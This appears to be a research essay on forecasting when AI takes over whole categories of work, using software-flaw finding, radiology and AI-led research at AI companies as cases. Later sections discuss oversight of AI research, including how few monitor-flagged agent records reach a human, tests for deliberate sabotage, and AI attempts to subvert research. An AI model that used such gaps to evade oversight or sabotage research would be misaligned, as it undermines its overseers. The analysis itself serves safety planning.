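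**Integration.** A typical AI product checks one type of scan for one or a few conditions, so a hospital needs many products to cover its work. Each has to connect to the hospital's image archive and perform well on its scanners and patients. England's health service set out to give 66 hospital trusts AI tools for chest scans. Ramsay and colleagues (2025) found that contracts took four to ten months longer than planned, and that 23 trusts still weren't using the tools in June 2025, a year and a half after the contracts were due to be complete.

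Dhanoa and colleagues observed radiologists in three Canadian hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. Even an AI system that read every image perfectly and needed no checking would have freed only about a third of their time. A system that halved reading time would have saved 18%, which hospitals short of radiologists could easily have filled with more scans.

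It is hard to say which of these mattered most, because they usually occur together. The history of computer-aided detection suggests that payment can overcome the integration problem. It doesn't show that payment could have replaced the radiologist, because Medicare paid for an aid to radiologists, who still read every image.

"Radiology" was also far too broad a category to forecast. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial there, which Lång and colleagues first reported in 2023, used AI to decide which of about 40,000 women's mammograms needed only one reader. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings than in the group with standard double reading and found at least as many cancers. The second reading of mammograms could therefore switch suddenly to AI while radiologists remain in demand.

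### The two cases, indicator by indicator

| Indicator | Finding software flaws | Reading medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Correct alarm, 10 to 22 months early | False alarm from 2017 |
| Cost including checks | Correct alarm in August 2025 | No alarm, because a doctor still reads each image |
| Maturity of tools | AI could use ordinary programming tools | Hundreds of narrow products, slow to install |
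| Results in real use | Correct alarm from late 2024, but average report quality was misleading | Slow growth, so no alarm |
| Experts' forecasts | Too low | Too early |
| Permission to start | Seldom needed to search open-source code | Needed from regulators, hospitals and insurers |

Test results rose in both fields, so an observer couldn't have used them alone to distinguish the surge from the slow adoption. Product approvals would have added to the false alarm in radiology. The fields did differ in how easily results could be checked and whether permission was needed, and an observer could have known both in advance. A security researcher can often confirm a flaw by running the program, and needs no contract with anyone to search public code. A hospital may have to wait months or years to learn whether a reading was right, and can't let a machine sign a report.

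Comparisons within each case support the same explanation. Once a flaw in open-source software needs a volunteer's attention, progress slows to the volunteers' pace. In Swedish screening, a second reader was already checking the first, so AI could replace some readings while every patient still had a doctor. These comparisons hold more constant than the one between software and medicine, but the explanations drawn from them also came after the results.

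### Why these cases can't give an error rate

This section includes flaw discovery because AI adoption surged there, and radiology because it didn't. The two cases can help explain how an indicator fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Suppose 100 task categories have had test results as strong as radiology's. AI might have taken over 99 of them within five years, which would make radiology a rare exception, or only one, which would make flaw discovery the exception. The two cases fit both possibilities equally well. Adding coding agents doesn't help, because they are also famous for having spread.

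The table of early signs for software flaws has the same problem as the counts of new firms, which came only from markets that took off. It leaves out impressive AI results in other fields that led nowhere. An alarm triggered by any result as striking as Big Sleep's might have given false alarms in dozens of those fields.

Deadlines matter too, because a forecast without a fixed date can never count as a false alarm. Hinton's prediction was wrong after five years, but if AI reads most scans without a doctor by 2036, some people will say the prediction was correct and just early.

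### A test that could measure the errors

Researchers could measure error rates by registering their forecasts before the outcome is known, as medical researchers register trials. They would first list several hundred task categories, drawn at random from a database of work such as O*NET so that unpromising ones were included. For each category, they would record the current AI share, the indicators, the exact rule that raises an alarm, and the deadline for the predicted flip, such as two years. A separate group that hadn't seen the alarms would then measure the AI share at regular intervals.

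The share needs only a rough measurement. Examining 50 randomly chosen pieces of finished work in each category would be enough to tell a share of 10% from one of 50%. For 300 categories, that means 15,000 pieces in each round, which is a lot of work but no more than a large survey. Getting honest records of how people produced each piece would be harder.

Suppose 30 of the 300 categories flip within two years, and the rule raised an alarm for 24 of those 30 and for 27 of the other 270.

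| | Flipped | Did not flip |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24 | 27 |
| No alarm | 6 | 243 |

The rule caught 80% of the flips and gave a false alarm in 10% of the categories that didn't flip. Because flips were rare, more than half of its alarms were still false. With only 30 flips, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 61% and 92%. The researchers should also test a simpler rule, such as raising an alarm whenever the AI share has doubled in six months. Safety teams can ignore the elaborate indicators if they do no better than the simpler rule.

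Some forecasters may not want to publish their alarms immediately, because an alarm about security work could help attackers and a public alarm could change what firms do. They could use a method from Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, which contains a short code for each secret finding, computed from its details. If anyone later altered the details, they would no longer match the code. Forecasters could publish such codes on the first day and reveal the forecasts at the deadline, so that anyone could check that the forecasts hadn't been changed.

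## How much warning safety teams would get

For coding at Anthropic and for software flaws, the useful alarms came four months to almost two years ahead. Whether that is enough depends on which precautions a safety team needs to take, since some take weeks and others take years. It also depends on how many alarms are false and on who can see the data. The hardest case is AI research inside AI companies, where AI may have gone from leading almost none of the work to leading half of it in about eight months.

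### What teams could do, and how long it takes

The last column of the table shows the highest AI share at which an alarm would still leave enough time before the share reaches 50%, assuming the odds of adoption double every two months.

| Step | Documented example | Time | Highest AI share for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give defenders early access | Project Glasswing's partners find over 10,000 software flaws (2026) | Under 2 months | 33% |
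| Get an outside assessment | METR examines research at Anthropic (2026) | 11 weeks | 29% |
| Warn defenders | Usual limit for keeping a new software flaw secret | 3 months | 26% |
| Build a harder test | METR adds longer tasks to its time horizon work (2026) | About 6 months | 11% |
| Expand human review | Facebook plans to add 3,000 content reviewers to its 4,500 (2017) | 12 months | 1.5% |
| Pass a narrow law | California's law on frontier AI, from bill to force (2025–2026) | 12 months | 1.5% |
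| Add monitoring and tighter security | Anthropic's "ASL-3" safeguards, from first description to use (2023–2025) | 20 months | 0.1% |
| Pass a broad law | The EU's AI Act, from proposal to force (2021–2024) | 39 months | 1 in 740,000 |

With a response time R and a doubling time D, the last column is

highest share = 1 / (1 + 2^(R/D))

An alarm triggered when AI did 5% of the work would leave time for the first four steps but not the others. To leave time for a broad law, the alarm would have to come when AI's share of the work was still too small for any survey to detect.

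Some of these steps could go faster in an emergency. Anthropic didn't activate its ASL-3 safeguards until it had a model it thought might need them, so it could perhaps have finished them sooner. But the figure for California leaves out a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

A company can restrict access to a model immediately, which gives everyone else more time. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in stages over almost nine months. Restricting access works only until another company offers a similar model without the restrictions.

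Preparation is also not the only thing that uses up the lead time:

lead time ≥ publication delay + decision time + response time

If a measurement comes out two months late, managers take a month to decide, and preparation takes six months, the alarm has to come nine months ahead. The highest share at which the alarm can be set then falls from 11% to about 4%. Teams can shorten the decision time by agreeing beforehand on what they will do at a given reading, such as hiring 20 reviewers once AI writes 5% of a firm's contracts.

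### How many alarms would be right

Suppose an indicator has the same error rates as in the earlier example of 300 categories (it catches 80% of flips and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other categories), but only 5 of 100 task categories flip within a year. On average, it correctly flags 4 categories, misses one flip, and wrongly flags 9.5 of the other 95 categories. Only 4 of the 13 or 14 alarms are right.

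The indicator classifies about 90% of the categories correctly, but each alarm has only a 30% chance of being right, because flips are even rarer than in that example. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Average number of alarms | Right alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.5 | 4 | 30% |
| The indicator catches every flip | 14.5 | 5 | 34% |
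| It gives half as many false alarms | 8.8 | 4 | 46% |
| Ten categories flip instead of five | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| One category flips | 10.7 | 0.8 | 7% |
| A second, independent indicator has to agree | 4.2 | 3.2 | 77% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last missed flip. Requiring a second indicator helps most, but it misses nearly two of the five flips, and waiting for the second signal uses up lead time. The benefit also depends on the two indicators making errors independently, which is unlikely if both respond to the same event, such as a new model release.

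### When a weak alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if the precaution costs little compared with the harm it would prevent. In the example, a category with an alarm has a 30% chance of flipping, compared with about 1.2% (1 in 86.5) for a category without one. Suppose each flip would cause $10 million of harm and a precaution would prevent all of it.

The indicator affects a team's decision only if the precaution costs between about $120,000 and $3 million per category. Below that range, the team should take the precaution in every category, even without an alarm. Above it, the precaution isn't worth taking even after an alarm. For example, taking a $1 million precaution in every category would cost $100 million and prevent $50 million of harm, while taking it only after alarms would cost $13.5 million and prevent $40 million of harm.

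Splitting an expensive precaution into stages can make the first stage worth doing on an uncertain warning. A team that can't justify hiring 50 reviewers on a 30% chance of sudden adoption might still write the training course, agree terms with a staffing agency and test the review software. The team can then finish sooner if the warning proves right, and much of the preparation may be useful for another category if it doesn't.

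### AI-led research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. This definition is close to that of the AI share, so the estimate is one of the few published measurements of a possible flip in progress.

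IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it from 0 to 5, where 4 means AI leads and 5 means full autonomy. None of the work reached level 5.

If the share was 1% in February and followed a logistic curve, its odds doubled about every five weeks. It would have passed 50% in early October, three weeks after Anthropic published the figures. Three weeks is too short for any step in the first table except perhaps early access for defenders.

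But infinitely many curves pass through two points, and there is no third point to test them against. "Under 1%" is also an upper limit rather than a measured value. The table shows how much the forecast depends on the assumptions.

| Assumed path of the AI-led share | Date it passes 50% | Warning from 17 September |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, from 1% in February | Early October 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Logistic, from 0.1% in February | Mid-September 2026 | None |
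| Straight line, from 1% in February | Early February 2027 | Under 5 months |
| Levels off at 30% | Never | Not applicable |

The rating scale may exaggerate how sudden the change was. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, and at least 64% of all the work was exactly one level below "leads". If much of the work was already near that boundary in February, a small improvement could have moved a quarter of it across. Another small improvement could do the same for work that is just below the boundary now. Another weakness is that one Claude model rated what another found, and the two could share the same misconceptions.

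OpenAI's agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so the odds doubled about every four and a half months, compared with every five weeks at Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's figure is a success rate, Anthropic's is a share of work, and the companies differ. Still, a success rate would be expected to rise more slowly than a share of work if ability improves gradually and staff hand over a kind of task once AI is good enough at it.

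Google DeepMind gave a different account. In October, the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may refer to different periods or different kinds of gain, but outsiders can't tell without the underlying data.

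### What METR's assessment added

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results of METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, when it examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

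Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a formal threshold for AI-accelerated progress. One of two ways to meet it is for the company to observe or expect two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the speed-up. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below double the normal pace, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version.

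METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

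Zinner also compares three versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not name those models or give a date for them.

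Almost four months passed between 15 July and that announcement. On the logistic curve that starts at 1%, the AI-led share would have risen from about 16% to 66% in that time. If a company with all the internal data can take that long to decide whether it has crossed its own threshold, outsiders should also allow for a long decision time.

The pace of progress is also a late signal of how much faster researchers are working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

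algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

AI would have to multiply research labour by nine to triple algorithmic progress with the same computing power. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would take roughly four to nine times as much research labour, and somewhat more by now because new ideas get harder to find.

In the model, if AI doubled research labour, algorithmic progress would speed up by 41% and the overall pace by only 21% to 28%. An early alarm would have to detect that increase, but METR's own estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so its method could hardly distinguish it from no change. A direct measurement of how much AI speeds up researchers would give earlier warning if it were reliable. A staff survey is the obvious source, but METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's survey provided little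 evidence. Among other problems, the sample was too small and the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR asked for more leading indicators.

### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research done by AI. They treat the first two in the table as leading indicators and say that many of the others are lagging, but they don't classify each one. The table groups the rest by what each metric measures.

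| Timing | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Leading | AI's results on research tasks; trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams |
| Possibly leading | Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for unwanted behaviour such as cheating; lists of what AI may do without approval |
| Roughly current | Staff surveys; AI's part in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; how the company divides its computing power |
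| Lagging | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research; number of researchers; computing's share of research spending |

A list of what AI is permitted to do could give early warning, because a company normally allows AI to start training runs before AI starts one. But the list may not match practice, for example if staff approve every request without reading it. Spending shares are harder to interpret. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, computing's share is 75%. A 20% rise in the price of computing would lift that share to 78%, even if AI was doing no more of the research than before.

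Several of the metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap because more AI work creates more to check, and researchers who no longer write the code may lose the knowledge they need to check it. AI can also narrow the gap, because it leaves detailed logs, can help with the checking and frees researchers' time. A company may also leave some of its oversight capacity unused to save money or time.

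The gap is hard to measure because people see so few of the records that monitoring systems flag. One of Anthropic's systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those reach a person, IT之家 reports. At 15 minutes per record, reading the 50 would take about 12 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take 625 people working full time. There may be no gap, because the system may be correctly setting the rest aside. Anthropic could check by having people read a random sample of the records the system doesn't escalate, or by planting sabotage and counting how much of it reaches a person.

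For AI research, the most important change may also come after the share passes 50%. Suppose AI does its part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole process would then be twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90% and twenty times as fast at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% adds only five percentage points to the AI share but doubles the pace. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that automating a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

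### CSET's indicators and Epoch AI's task list

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the same subject in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the indicators from the workshop into three groups. The first two, measures of general ability, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, and benchmarks for AI research, may lead real use. The third group is signs from inside AI companies, such as hiring and the size of the tasks that staff delegate, which reflect real use but probably trail it. This group also includes how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. If that delay grew, the public would see less of what AI can do.

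Toner and colleagues also describe four levels of research work, from engineering up through running experiments and having ideas to setting strategy. The time AI takes to reach each level could help predict when it will reach the highest, but they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two. Anthropic has since reported some evidence close to the third level, having ideas. It compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

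The workshop's participants doubted that better data would settle the main disagreement, which is whether progress will explode or plateau. Those who expect an explosion think each newly automated task helps automate the next, while those who expect a plateau think it was just one of the easy tasks. Both views fit the same measurements until a bottleneck appears or fails to appear.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) addresses a more basic problem, the lack of an agreed list of what AI researchers do. The US government's database describes the nearest occupation using tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop computer solutions. Epoch AI listed over 60 narrower tasks in six groups. For example, the group for running things includes monitoring a training run and fixing its problems. Epoch AI split a task further whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different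 times, which is a good rule for choosing task categories.

Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 and called the ratings subjective. Anthropic's 26% figure uses this scale. The proposal came out on 17 June and Anthropic's figures followed three months later, so companies can start using a new measure quickly when they want to. If other developers rated their work on the same scale every month, and outsiders checked a sample of the ratings, there would soon be enough data points to test a curve.

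### Who holds the data

Outsiders depend mostly on what AI companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues call these releases patchy and note that the EU's code of practice and California's law do little to reveal how far AI has automated AI research. Even METR, which had unusual access, agreed to let Anthropic redact anything not already public, as long as METR could disclose that there were redactions.

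For other kinds of work, AI suppliers could publish monthly totals of use by task category without naming customers. A supplier would see a sudden rise in contract review within days, long before it showed up in a survey. But the supplier would not see work done without its products, so estimating AI's share of a task category would still require a survey of the whole category. Combining totals from several suppliers would also prevent a customer's switch between them from looking like new adoption.

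Chan and colleagues recommend reporting the most sensitive metrics to governments confidentially, perhaps with industry averages published. They suggest that outsiders start by estimating computing use and researcher numbers from public sources. Legal duties to report could reduce informal sharing by companies, which some officials at the CSET workshop valued, because company lawyers might restrict it. Whistleblower protections would help reveal facts that a company prefers not to report at all.

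The companies' own safety frameworks cover AI research, but they mainly track ability and the pace of progress. Besides its threshold for compressing two years of AI progress into one, Anthropic has one for a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could greatly accelerate AI development. These thresholds would give little warning of a deployment surge in contract review or customer service, because they don't measure how much of such work AI does.

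### How published indicators could mislead

Once an indicator has consequences, companies have a reason to influence it. A developer that fears regulation could understate how much research AI does, and one seeking investors could overstate it. Either could do this without lying. For example, counting a brief human approval as "collaboration" would move a task from level 4 to level 3 and lower the AI-led share. Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble those in a benchmark, which raises the score more than it improves AI's usefulness at work.

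Publishing an indicator can also speed up the change it is meant to predict. British firms told interviewers that they had adopted AI to keep up with competitors, so an official alarm that AI was about to take over translation might persuade hesitant firms to switch. The alarm would then look like a better prediction than it was. In AI research, Anthropic similarly said that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

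Teams could reduce these problems by giving the most sensitive readings to regulators first and publishing them later. But a delay of three months would have used up all the warning time in most versions of the Anthropic forecast. A better compromise might be to publish the overall reading immediately and withhold the details of how a company achieved it. Independent checks on a random sample of tasks would make the reading harder to manipulate.

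### Preparing without a prediction

Helen Toner's 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes using "adaptation buffers", the time between when an AI system first has a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders can use this time to repair software or improve screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. The buffer starts with a demonstration that people can observe, so nobody has to forecast an adoption curve.

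The rate at which AI prices fall gives a rough estimate of the buffer's length. If an attack costs ten times what most criminals can afford, and the price of AI of a given quality halves every seven months, the buffer is about 23 months. If progress and price declines both become twice as fast, it shrinks to less than a year. The buffer can also run out before the public knows it has started, if a company uses a model internally for months without disclosing what the model can do.

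Toner and colleagues recommend "low-regret" measures, worth taking however fast AI develops. These include better defences against cyberattacks, emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI ability, and preparations for job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow diffusion, also favour building resilience over relying on one forecast. They agree on this despite very different expectations, which is a good sign for measures that have to work whether change is fast or slow.

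The earlier example shows when general preparation can work better than prediction. The indicator misses one flip in five. If each of the 100 task categories has an independent 5% chance of flipping in a year, eight or fewer will flip in 94% of years, so a safety organisation that could respond to any eight flips would usually be ready for all of them without knowing in advance which they would be.

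The weak assumption is that flips happen independently, because one new model could set off 20 in the same month. General capacity also can't replace every specialised safeguard. People who can check AI-written contracts can't necessarily tell whether an AI agent has sabotaged a training run, and a company that waits for the flip before training someone to detect sabotage will be too late.
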